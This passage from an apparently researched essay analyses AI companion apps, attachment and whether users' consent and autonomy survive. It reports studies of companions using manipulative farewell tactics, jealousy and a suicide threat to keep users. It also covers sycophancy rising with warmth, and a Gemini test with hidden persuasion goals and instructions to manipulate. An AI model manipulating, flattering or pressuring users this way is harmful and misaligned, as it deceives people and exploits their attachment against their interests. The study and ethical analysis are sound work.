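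People who used the relationship-seeking versions were 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended than people who used the relationship-avoiding ones. They also felt 10.3 points better understood and were 2.7 points more reliant on the AI. These differences are modest, but the participants were paid members of the public who had not sought a companion. Attachment was highest at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and lower at the full dose, which seems to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 had a dose of 0.28, slightly closer to 0.5 than to zero.

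Over the month, how much people liked the AI began to diverge from how much they wanted it. They found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, their sadness at parting grew, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, those who had used the relationship-seeking versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

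About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Discussing emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI, rather than policy with a relationship-avoiding one, led to about one more such case per 11 people.

Excitement fades as attachment grows in many good marriages too, so this pattern is not necessarily a bad sign. But Kirk and colleagues point out that attachment in a healthy relationship comes with other benefits. In their trial, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and the relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on their emotional health or social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had talked to the AI only once suggests that the policy conversations did some good, rather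 than that the emotional ones did harm, but that comparison was not randomized.

People could easily tell whether their AI had a memory, but memory again had mostly no effect on their attachment or wellbeing. Even without memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalised than the others by 13 points, so a warm manner can apparently make people feel known by a system that has no information about them.

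Hwang and colleagues found something similar when they asked 110 people who already had AI companions to chat once a week with a generic chatbot. By the third week, these users' perceptions of the chatbot had begun to converge with their perceptions of their own companions.

### When users say goodbye

Nora decided to stay after the companion pleaded with her, and apps often do this. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, the researchers classed 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye as emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. They found no manipulative replies on the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish.

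They then tested whether such replies work in an experiment with 1,161 US adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes to a companion that ran on GPT-4, then said goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics from the apps, and the person could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average further messages |
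|---|---|---|---|
| Says a plain goodbye | – | 16 | 0.23 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 | 3.60 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 | 1.59 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.46 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 0.98 |
| Says that it needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.93 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a plain goodbye, but even the most effective added less than a minute and a half on average. People were also often reluctant to keep talking. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a tactic, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many people were just being polite, and some were annoyed, including one who replied "weirdo". Curiosity helped explain why the hint about one more thing worked so well, and anger explained some of the extra messages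 from all the tactics. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect.

Attachment does not seem necessary for this to work. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. But ten extra minutes is a very weak test of attachment. The plea Nora received resembles the one in the bottom row of the table, which had the smallest effect on strangers. De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually arises between people who are already close, so the same plea could be much more effective after a year, though their experiments can't show how much more.

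### People who tried to leave

The interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* give some idea of what leaving is like after weeks or months. Only six of the 16 young adults had ended their AI relationships. One woman had decided to delete her companion after her exams, but their farewell conversation made her second-guess the decision. Another woman's companion called her names, objected to her clothes, and threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up with it. Both relationships ended, though the second woman says she is now scared to try another. A young man wanted to leave the app Kindroid but could not stick to his decision, because its characters waved and moved their mouths like living people.

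Others stayed and adapted. One woman's companion acted jealous when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend". Another woman had to swear repeatedly that she loved her companion, which kept asking whether she was there only because it met one of her needs. She came to think it might need company more than she did.

The interviews can't show how common such experiences are, because they cover only a few people, some of whom the researchers recruited through their online posts about their AI relationships. They do show that pressure to stay can affect people who recognise it. The woman who renamed her boyfriend knew her companion was being possessive and disliked it, but still changed how she talked about her own life.

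### Noticing influence and resisting it

Whether attachment itself makes people easier to persuade matters for premise 2. Kirk and colleagues collected data on this in their trials through weekly tasks, in which participants discussed moral dilemmas, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to continue with the study. They left the results for a separate manuscript, so the attachment findings alone do not settle the question.

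The other evidence is indirect and mixed. The relationship-seeking versions slightly increased reliance, a measure that included acting on the AI's advice. But in the flood-barrier experiment, people who had more emotional trust in the assistant were less persuaded by it, while those who had more trust in its competence were more persuaded. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the conversation, so they can't tell whether trust affected persuasion or persuasion affected trust.

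Friendlier models also tend to agree with their users more. When Kirk and colleagues tested doses slightly beyond those in the trials, their measure of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. A companion like that might mostly strengthen opinions Nora already holds. If she was already nervous about moving abroad, that could be enough to keep her at home.

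Comparing friendly and cold versions of an AI would not fully show what the user's attachment adds, because any difference could come from the AI's manner instead. A cleaner test would give attached and unattached users the same arguments.

Premise 2 also treats noticing and resisting as alternatives, but people can do one without the other. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a farewell exchange, and they rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. But the hint about one more thing, which had kept people in the conversation longest, made them no more inclined to stop using the app or warn others about it. Replies in which the companion claimed to need the user or described holding her back made people much more inclined to do both. A company trying to keep its users would therefore do better to have the companion hint at something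 more than plead with them to stay.

Some influence is harder to notice. In the experiment behind *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the instructions described the chatbot as a neutral ethics coach and told it not to state which way it was trying to shift people's judgements. It shifted them without telling participants what it was doing, though some may have guessed.

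Nora's three choices differ in the same way. When the companion begs her to stay, she can see that the plea is meant to keep her there, so if her choice is defective, it is probably because she finds the plea hard to resist. The message about the premium plan is milder and harder to recognise as a sales pitch. The advice about the job is the hardest to recognise as one-sided, because she would have to think about what the companion left out.

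This evidence is too weak to support premise 2 as a general claim about people who use AI companions. Even the most effective farewell tactic kept people for under two minutes on average, and at least two of the young adults left companions that had pressed them to stay. A narrower and more plausible claim is that attachment can make some people keep wanting a companion they enjoy less, and that they barely object to some of the tactics that work on them.

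## Whether inequality between partners invalidates consent

Premise 3 of the asymmetry argument makes one claim about consent and another about autonomy. The consent claim is easier to test because philosophers, courts and universities have argued since the 1980s about a similar case, in which a professor has an affair with an adult student who wants one.

### What defeats consent

To consent is to waive a right. By default, nobody may touch Nora's body, take her money or read her private messages. When she consents, she lifts one of these bans for a particular person and purpose. *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty, 2013) gives the example of a customer who lets a hairdresser touch her hair. She has not let him touch the rest of her body, and she can withdraw her permission at any point. If her consent is invalid, it doesn't lift the ban, and the hairdresser wrongs her by touching her hair.

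Philosophers usually say that incapacity (such as being very drunk), deception and coercion invalidate consent, matching the three criteria from medical ethics. To show that inequality does too, a defender of premise 3 would need a case in which a competent adult agrees to something without being deceived or coerced, but her consent is still invalid because her partner knows more or argues better.

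Ordinary medicine suggests that inequality alone does not invalidate consent. A surgeon knows vastly more than her patient, may have talked hundreds of people into the same operation, and often meets the patient when he is frightened. Patients still validly consent to surgery every day. Because she knows more, the surgeon has a duty to explain the main risks. If she hides them, the concealment invalidates the consent, not the inequality.

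Inequality alone does not explain coercion either. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, imagines a customer who wants to get into the VIP area of a nearly bankrupt nightclub. In one version, he tells the owner that he will stop coming unless she lets him in, which would cost the club $1,000. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost it the same amount. The owner lets him in both times. Her desperation and his power over her are the same in both versions, but her consent is valid only in the first, because he is entitled to take his business elsewhere but not to slander her.

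Dougherty concludes that consent is normally invalid when a person agrees only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing, she has a legitimate complaint about that penalty, and her complaint concerns how it changes her incentives. Being cleverer than someone does not attach a penalty to her refusal. The principle also doesn't require anyone to intend to control her. If a woman agrees to something for fear that a man will smash her glasses, as he is known to do to people who refuse him, her consent is invalid whatever he intends. We can therefore ask whether an AI companion's conduct invalidates a user's consent without first settling whether the AI has intentions.

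Inequality between partners makes deception and coercion more likely to succeed, though it is not itself a form of either. A partner who knows more can lie with less risk of being caught, and one who understands the other person well can tell which lie or threat would work on them.

The best case for treating inequality as a fourth defeater of consent involves an AI that could persuade its human partner to agree to anything. Her "yes" would not show what she wanted, since she would have agreed to the opposite too. Her consent would seem invalid even if nobody had lied to her or threatened her. But it would be invalid because she could not have refused, which is closer to incapacity than to inequality. Current AI systems don't seem to have this power. In the study by Moore and colleagues, about half of the people who argued with GPT-5 barely changed their minds.

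### Professors and students

Universities have mostly held that a large enough gap in power rules out consent. In *Sex as a Pedagogical Failure*, Srinivasan traces how they came to this view. In 1983 a Harvard dean told staff that affairs with students they taught were always wrong because such relationships were "fundamentally asymmetric". In 1986 the US Supreme Court heard the case of Mechelle Vinson, a bank teller whose supervisor had coerced her into sex over four years. The court held that an employee's "voluntary" participation was no defence to a claim of sexual harassment, because the question was whether the employee had welcomed the advances.

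Universities extended this reasoning to students. By one estimate, 17% of American universities had policies on consensual relationships in 1989. In a 2014 survey the figure was 84%, and 98% of the schools cited the difference in power to justify their restrictions.

Srinivasan argues that this justification must rest on coercion or on incapacity. If it rests on coercion, the student agrees because she fears what the professor might do if she refuses, as Vinson might have feared for her job. Such fear is a good reason to doubt her consent, but many students are not afraid, and some start the affair themselves. If it rests on incapacity, no student can consent to sex with a professor, however much she wants it. Feminist critics objected in the 1980s that this turned the rapist's "no means yes" into "yes means no" and treated adult women as children.

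Rees and Ichikawa (2024), in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, develop the objection with an invented 20-year-old student called Taylor. Her married professor, in his mid-40s, notices her infatuation with him and encourages it with personal messages and innuendo until she kisses him. They have a secret affair for a couple of months. Rees and Ichikawa think that the professor seriously wrongs Taylor and that universities have good reason to forbid such affairs, but they think she consented.

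If Taylor was not competent to agree, it is hard to say what she was incompetent at, since she can vote, get a tattoo and choose other lovers. Saying that she is incompetent only when the man has power over her doesn't explain the verdict, because it defines her incompetence to fit the verdict. Saying that Nora is competent to decide everything except what her companion suggests has the same problem.

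Rees and Ichikawa also think denying that someone consented can harm the person it is meant to protect. They call this harm "agential demotion", which means treating someone who can consent as if she could not. Suppose that some years later Taylor comes to see the affair as wrong. If only a lack of consent could make it wrong, she would have to conclude that she had been incapable of choosing, and she might start to distrust her judgement about other things.

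They hold that a person is usually the best judge of whether she consented, and that if she thinks someone has sexually mistreated her, she is probably right. Her belief that nobody has mistreated her is much weaker evidence, because people often recognise mistreatment only years later. By the same reasoning, when users of AI companions insist that they chose freely, this is good evidence that they consented, but not that the provider treated them well.

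Rees and Ichikawa admit that they are more confident that the professor wrongs Taylor than of any explanation why. Srinivasan offers an explanation. A teacher knows things that the student wants to know, and teaching carries an implicit promise to reduce that gap in knowledge. Students sometimes fall in love with their teachers partly because they want what the teacher has.

Srinivasan compares a student's desire for her teacher with what Freud called transference, in which patients direct at their analyst feelings they once had for a parent. Freud held that the analyst must use these feelings for the treatment and never return them. Srinivasan argues that a good teacher similarly turns the student's desire towards the subject, and that a teacher who dates her instead has failed her as a teacher, even if she consented enthusiastically.

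This explanation does not apply to most AI companions, because it depends on a promise to reduce the gap and companions rarely come with one. Nora, for example, didn't download the app for that purpose. The argument fits better when someone uses a chatbot as a tutor and drifts into a romance with it. It also shows how a relationship can be wrong even though both sides agreed to it, because the romance led the stronger party to neglect a duty. Whether providers have such a duty is a question for fiduciary ethics.

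### Pressure short of coercion

Nora's companion pleaded with her but never threatened her. In her 2004 essay *Seduction, Rape, and Coercion*, the philosopher Sarah Conly asked whether this milder pressure invalidates consent to sex. Anderson sets out and then criticises Conly's answer in *Sex under pressure*.

Conly describes a seducer who wheedles, whines and plays on guilt until the other person does something she would have rejected with a moment to reflect. To decide whether this is coercion, Conly uses a test from the legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer. Under this test, the penalty for refusing must be bad enough to leave the person no real choice, and the other party must have no right to impose it.

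Most seduction fails this test. A man who says he will end a relationship unless it includes sex is relying on his partner's fear of losing him, but he is entitled to leave. Conly compares him to a pushy salesman, who may talk you into a bad purchase but does not rob you. Wertheimer adds that respecting a woman's sexual autonomy means giving her a good deal of authority to make sex permissible by consenting. Discounting her consent because her suitor behaved badly takes away some of that authority.

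Anderson agrees that such pressure is not rape but thinks Conly focuses too narrowly on the two people involved. Pressure from a stranger on the street rarely works, because one can walk away without losing anything. When a man presses a woman for sex, his whining has more force because some men become violent when refused, and she may not be able to tell that he never would. Some studies suggest that women pressure men for sex about as often as men pressure women, but a man can usually leave without fear. The same behaviour can therefore be a worse wrong when a man does it to a woman.

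The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Anderson leaves open whether consent under such pressure is valid and denies only that its validity settles whether the man behaved acceptably. Premise 3 is about validity, so Anderson's reply doesn't defend it.

The reply does raise the question of what gives a companion's pleas their force. Nora faces no violence and can close the app, but she may be lonely, and leaving could mean losing a year of shared memories that exist nowhere else. De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewells on most of the apps they tested, so the pressure is also common across the industry. If Anderson's approach is right, criticism is better aimed at how companies build companions than at how one user responded to one message.

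Patwardhan (2024), in *Sulking into Sex*, challenges Conly and Wertheimer more directly, arguing that sulking by a close partner can amount to coercion and often invalidates consent. The sulker withdraws while staying near enough for the other partner to notice, and typically blames her for refusing something she had every right to refuse. She may feel guilty, lose the sulker's goodwill and have to work to restore it. The sulking typically lasts a long time, spreads into other parts of life and becomes a habit. One woman whose account Patwardhan quotes often let her husband have sex with her because it was the easiest way to get some peace.

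Some of the companions described in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* similarly showed jealousy or demanded declarations of love. A companion that turned cold for days whenever its user went out with friends would come close to Patwardhan's description, but one that sent a single sad message would not.

Consent given under pressure can also be valid and still leave grounds for complaint. Woodard, in *Bad Sex and Consent*, calls consent a minimal standard, which in some cases removes only one ground for complaint. One of Woodard's examples is "Cat Person", a 2017 short story in which a 20-year-old student goes home with an older man and realises that she no longer wants to sleep with him. She isn't afraid of him, but she goes through with it because stopping would seem rude after she has encouraged him. Woodard counts this as consensual sex that can still leave a person feeling violated.

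Politeness affects how people treat software too, as it did in the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. Sending a few extra messages does little harm, but the same reluctance to be rude could keep someone in a relationship with an AI companion for much longer.

### Deception about love

Deception threatens a user's consent more seriously than pressure does, because AI companions often talk as if they had feelings. Dougherty (2013) takes a strict view of deception between people, arguing that deceiving someone into sex invalidates her consent whenever the deception hides a deal-breaker. A deal-breaker is a feature that would make her unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. It can be anything that matters enough to her, including her partner's job, his opinion of animals or whether he loves her.

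In one of Dougherty's arguments, Aisha asks to leave her dog in a friend's flat. She knows he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him it is a Great Dane, and he gives her the key. When he comes home and finds a Chihuahua, Aisha can't defend herself by saying that he agreed to let in her dog, because he agreed to a Great Dane. Dougherty's explanation is that people waive only the rights they intend to waive, and he sees no reason why this should be different for sex.

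Most people think that only lies about central matters invalidate consent to sex, such as when a man impersonates a woman's husband. Dougherty replies that this view requires someone else to decide which features of sex are central, when each person should decide for herself. A declaration of love describes the speaker's feelings at that moment. If a woman would not have agreed to sex without being loved, a false declaration invalidates her consent.

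The main objection to Dougherty's theory is that it invalidates too much consent. Suppose Courtney lets a friend store some old skis in her basement, and neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. If Courtney would have refused had she known, the theory implies that her consent was invalid. Dougherty accepts this, and says that the friend's ignorance excuses the friend completely.

In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) reply that ignorance is not always a good excuse. Two people about to have sex after a first date can be fairly sure that each has some unknown trait that would put the other off. If any such trait invalidates consent, they should spend at least an hour checking for deal-breakers first, which is absurd. Dougherty's theory also seems to count some regretted sex as nonconsensual, because people often learn afterwards that an experience had a feature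 they would have refused. Bromwich and Millum agree that lies can invalidate consent to sex, but they think this is because the liar takes control of the decision, not simply because the other person was missing a fact.

In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) argue that the problem lies in what the consent covers. If a man secretly removes a condom, his partner's consent was valid, but it covered only sex with a condom. On this view, conventions about what words mean help settle what an agreement covers, which is why white lies usually leave consent intact.

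A later survey, Dougherty's *Deception and Consent*, separates theories based on the duties of the person receiving consent from theories based on what the person giving it must know. Suppose an AI companion has no feelings but tells its user that it loves her. Nobody at the provider decided that it should say this. It learned to talk this way from text written by people in love. If consent depends on what the user knows, her false belief that the companion loves her could be enough to invalidate her consent. If it depends on the provider's duties, her consent fails only if the provider had a duty not to sell a product that talks like this.

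Whether an AI companion's "I'll miss you" deceives a user depends partly on whether she believes it. Dougherty points out that sweet nothings don't fool the regulars at a bar where nobody tells the truth. Some users may treat such declarations as lines in a story they are writing with the companion. Others take them seriously, including at least one of the young adults interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*.

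It is also unclear whether a system's statement that it misses a user is false, because nobody knows for certain whether AI systems have feelings. This uncertainty does not fully excuse providers, because Dougherty holds people responsible for recklessly risking deception as well as for lying on purpose. A provider takes such a risk if it lets its system tell users who are about to cancel that it misses them, without good evidence that the system misses anyone.

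If a user believes a false statement but the truth would not have changed her mind, her consent is still valid. Many users might stay even if they were certain that their companion felt nothing, because they value the conversations themselves. Dougherty's theory implies that the consent of those who would leave is invalid. He grants that it is hard to know another person's deal-breakers, and this excuses many human lovers. The excuse is weaker for a provider whose system has a year of a user's messages, perhaps including one in which she said she could never stay with something that didn't care about her.

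This argument applies only partly here. Dougherty was writing about sex, where a failure of consent is grave because of what one person does to another's body, whereas Nora gives her companion's provider money and information. According to the survey, people tolerate more deception in commerce, where sellers may exaggerate a little but may not deceive buyers about critical features of a product. Affection could well be a critical feature of an app that advertises a "Loving Boyfriend".

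### What a user agrees to, and with whom

"Consenting to a relationship with an AI" can refer to several agreements, and one may be valid when another is not.

| What the user agrees to | What this permits | What could invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Using the app | The provider may charge her and send her messages, including sexual ones if she asks for them | She is a child, or the provider hides important terms |
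| Disclosing personal things | The provider may store and use what she writes | She believes that nobody but the companion has access to it |
| Becoming attached | Possibly, design choices that encourage attachment | She does not know about those choices |
| Buying something later | A new charge | A false claim about the product or the companion's feelings |
| Staying | The charges and the use of her data continue | Threats, or a long campaign of blame |

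Attachment differs from the others because it happens to a person and is not something she permits someone else to do. At most she can accept the risk of it, as people do when they start dating. But she needs some idea of the risk to accept it, and people who drift into a romance with a general chatbot may never have considered it. Accepting that risk also does not mean agreeing in advance to whatever the attachment later leads her to do, so each new purchase needs its own consent.

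Consent is also given to a particular party, and it releases that party from a duty. Nora talks to the companion, but the provider takes her money and stores her messages, so the provider needs her consent. Whether the companion needs it too depends on whether an AI system can owe duties, which is doubtful for current systems.

Dougherty's work on duress suggests that a provider would have a poor defence if it argued that any pressure on Nora came from the companion, in words that no employee wrote. In one of his cases, a bully threatens to smash a woman's glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. She asks, and the stranger knows why. Her consent is invalid, and the stranger would wrong her by pinching her, even though the threat came from someone else.

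Dougherty allows an exception. Suppose a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, and she asks the bystander to do it because she prefers to keep the vase. Her request is valid because the bystander cannot stop the bully and is doing what she wants in the circumstances. The provider of an AI companion usually can't claim this exception, because it can change how the companion behaves.

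### Nora's three choices

Nora's upgrade was probably valid. A bad day at work doesn't remove her capacity to decide, the companion didn't threaten her, and the premium plan extends its memory as promised. The doubt comes from the message that the companion hates losing parts of their conversations. If she would have paid for the longer memory anyway, the message makes no difference to her consent. If she paid only to spare the companion's feelings and it has none, Dougherty's theory implies that her consent was invalid. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa's approach seems more favourable to the provider, because she agreed to buy a plan with more memory and got one.

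Her decision to stay also looks valid. The companion attached no penalty to leaving beyond the loss of the relationship, which is part of any break-up, and one plea is much milder than the sulking Patwardhan describes. She can still withdraw her permission at any time, including by cancelling tomorrow.

The verdict would change if the companion had threatened to kill itself, as one did in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. Dougherty argues that a threat can invalidate consent even if the harm would fall on someone else, as when a terrorist threatens to bomb a city unless a farmer agrees to be pinched. The companion's threat might well be empty, but Dougherty suggests that a bluff can also invalidate consent.

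The part of premise 3 about consent does not apply to the job, because Nora waived no right by turning it down. Even with true reasons, the companion may still have misled her if it left out the other side and led her to believe that it had weighed both. Whether that undermined her autonomy depends on whether one-sided advice from a trusted partner is persuasion or manipulation.

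## Persuasion, seduction and manipulation

Premise 3 of the asymmetry argument also includes the claim that Nora's choices are not autonomous if they result from influence that goes against her interests and that she could not reliably notice or resist. Philosophers who worry about such influence usually call it manipulation, but they define the term differently, and whether her companion manipulates her depends on the definition.

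### What makes influence manipulative

One account holds that manipulation bypasses reason, getting someone to act without engaging her ability to weigh reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) says subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked the way people imagine. Few everyday cases of manipulation work that way. A guilt trip only works on someone who understands what she is supposed to have done wrong and thinks about how to put it right, so it would not count as manipulation on this account. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, adds the case of a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. He relies on them to reason from his words to the conclusion that he is like them.

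On a looser version, manipulation either bypasses reasoning or corrupts it. Gorin thinks even this is too narrow. Suppose a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. Until then, he gives her sensible advice and tells her the truth to win her trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. She reasoned well throughout and had good grounds for trusting him. Gorin thinks that if she later found the plan in his journal, she could reasonably say he had been manipulating her all along. Manipulators care whether a reason will work, not whether it is good, so they use good reasons when those work best. The case isn't decisive, because one could say that the man was only preparing to manipulate her and never did so.

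*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits most deception and much targeted advertising, but not a teenager who nags her parents for a phone, because they know what she is doing and why. Peer pressure and guilt trips are often just as open.

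In a 1996 paper, *Manipulative Actions*, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on something that matters little to her choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this way, by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. But emotional blackmail need not create any faulty state of mind. If a man says he will sulk for a week unless his wife cancels her trip, and he means it, her belief about the sulk is true and her dread of it is reasonable.

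Cases like this lead some philosophers to count pressure short of coercion as manipulation. But pressure doesn't explain all manipulation either, since Iago misleads Othello without pressing him to do anything. Noggle has since tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that all manipulation induces a mistake. In his account, trickery gives a person a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets her to act against her own better judgement. But the wife who cancels her trip might reply that she made no mistake, because a quiet week was worth it.

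Most of these definitions assume a manipulator with intentions, which an AI system may lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different messages and keeps the ones that sell most. It could settle on guilt trips without anyone planning them. Michael Klenk's account covers this case because it defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method shows the other person a reason to do what the influencer wants. By this definition, a provider that tuned its companion's messages for sales without checking how they worked would be manipulating its users. But the definition may be too broad. It could also cover dressing up for a date, since people who do so don't usually consider whether the outfit gives the other person a reason to respond as they hope.

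### Whether people want to be seduced

Romance is a problem for all of these accounts, because few people want a lover who influences them only by giving reasons. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that courtship often involves manipulation, and may even require it. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, similarly hold that most people enjoy and desire seduction, although it almost always involves deception and self-deception. If a woman can welcome such influence from a human suitor and remain autonomous, it isn't obvious why she couldn't do the same with an AI companion.

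The philosopher Eric Cave takes a stricter view, which Tillman (2025) sets out and disputes in *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*. Cave objects to "unsavory seduction", which is deliberately trying to turn someone's unwillingness to have sex into willingness based on sexual desire, by changing her motives in a way that bypasses what she consciously cares about. Cave thinks that an autonomous person manages her own motives, deciding which to keep and which to drop, and that the seducer changes them without giving her that chance. On this view, it makes little moral difference if she ends up better at managing her motives. In *Boorish Sexual Pressuring and Significant Moral Risk*, Cave extends the criticism to pestering, wheedling and minor deceits between people who don't know each other well, arguing that such pressure always exposes the other person to a morally problematic risk.

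Tillman replies that people often enjoy giving up some rational control, as they do when they drink or dance, and that seduction can be ethical if it engages desires the person already has. An ethical seducer may heighten a feeling the other person is out of touch with, or remove an inhibition that keeps them from something they freely want. In one of Tillman's nonsexual examples, an aloof colleague named Stuart always says he should come out for drinks but declines an invitation to the office dinner because he fears that nobody likes him. You leave the restaurant's menu and a flyer for the comedy club next door on his desk, and put them back each time he throws them away. He comes to the dinner, tells the best jokes of the night and thanks you.

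Tillman argues, against Cave, that changing someone's motives is not clearly wrong if three conditions hold: the seducer leaves it open for both people to discover whether they want the same thing, the other person freely chose the desire in question, and the seducer's aim is permissible and takes account of the other person's wellbeing. This seems closer to the truth than Cave's rule, which would condemn much ordinary romance, such as candlelight and music. But the story about Stuart is charming largely because he goes in the end. If he had stayed at home, a colleague who spent the week retrieving flyers from his bin would look like a pest. Tillman advises seducers to proceed carefully and watch how the other person responds, which leaves them a lot of room to judge which inhibitions deserve respect.

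Tillman gives sound financial plans and not wanting to sleep with someone one doesn't love as examples of healthy inhibitions, and racial prejudice as an example of an unnecessary one. Nora's belief that the relationship was taking up too much of her life seems healthy, so a plea that overcame it would be hard to defend as ethical seduction. The upgrade is less clear. If she had long wished that the companion remembered more, its message may have prompted her to buy something she already wanted, but it may also have overridden a sensible reluctance to spend seven times as much.

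The third condition matters most for AI companions. Tillman contrasts a hi-fi salesman, who learns what music a customer loves and plays it to him, with a skin cream advertisement that exploits the insecurities of everyone who sees it. The salesman earns money from the sale but pays attention to the customer, while the advertisers are indifferent to the people they reach. An AI companion always seems as attentive as the salesman because it remembers what its user loves. But the provider's training determines whether the user's wellbeing affects what the companion says, and the user can't tell from its manner whether it does.

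### A partner who tells only the truth

The hardest case for every account is a companion that says only true and relevant things, chooses them with great skill, and supplies more of them than its user can check. Nora's companion came close to this when it argued against the job. AI systems already persuade people partly by giving them a lot of information, so this case may become common.

There is a good argument that such a companion respects her autonomy. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) treats giving someone reasons as an essential way of recognising that she can reason. She is free to reject a reason she finds weak, ask for the other side or talk to someone else. True information usually helps people get what they want. Every adviser also has to leave something out. A doctor who described every fact about an operation would never finish, and her patient would understand less.

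An AI partner has to select which facts to present, but that doesn't justify selecting them to produce a particular decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar defence of nudges (subtle influences that steer people towards better choices) and compares it to a crowded underground train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job off the train as the doors close.

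Truthful selection can do that. In another of Gorin's cases, a 90-year-old patient insists on a treatment that her doctor thinks is futile. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do. The two statements report the same fact, but after hearing his version she refuses the treatment as too risky. The wording led her to a decision that conflicts with how much she values any chance of better health.

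An AI companion can mislead someone who reasons perfectly well by selecting which true things to tell her. Suppose there are twelve equally weighty considerations about whether to take a job, six on each side, and the person deciding has thought of three for and three against. Her companion tells her the other three against. She now has six reasons to decline and three to accept, and all nine are true. If she knows that the companion looks only for reasons to decline, she can allow for that and search for what is missing. If she thinks that it reports whatever it finds, that false belief will lead her to conclude, reasonably, that the case for declining is stronger than it is.

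When an AI companion gives one-sided advice as a partner, its user may not realise that it has taken a side, and nobody argues the opposite. A barrister is also one-sided, but everyone in court knows which side she is on, and another barrister argues against her. The problem gets worse as the companion gives more reasons, because a user can examine three claims for herself but has to take most of forty on trust.

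This example doesn't fully fit Nora's case, because she herself could have listed the reasons for going. Her companion may instead have changed what she spent two weeks thinking about, which is the kind of fault Noggle's standard for attention covers. But if her father's health deserved most of her attention, the companion did nothing wrong by that standard, and may even have helped her.

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of her ability to judge what is good for her, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to decide. Offering her even good reasons can then insult her. A companion that kept bringing up Nora's father after she said she had thought about him would convey such distrust, whether or not it could feel any.

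Others accept much of this but explain it differently. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) argues that the persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will, so it matters whether Nora asked for the companion's opinion. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is paternalistic about her inquiry, in that it interferes with how she forms her beliefs for the sake of those beliefs. None of these views implies that her decision was not her own. A grown woman whose mother lectures her about her career may have good reason to feel insulted and still make up her own mind.

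Truthful persuasion therefore seems compatible with autonomy as long as the listener knows what the speaker is trying to achieve and has a fair chance to examine the rest of the evidence. Without that knowledge, the truth of each statement protects her much less.

### An AI told to manipulate and an AI told to persuade

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested something close to this case with their model Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictitious health supplements. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments, while the rest talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges.

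In all of these conversations, Gemini had the hidden goal of winning the person over to one option. With half of the people, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. With the other half, its instructions didn't mention such tactics, and it was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The table gives the share of people who switched from the opposite side to the one that Gemini or the cards promoted. The figures in brackets are odds ratios, which compare the odds of switching with those in the group that read cards. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

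| Topic | One-sided cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

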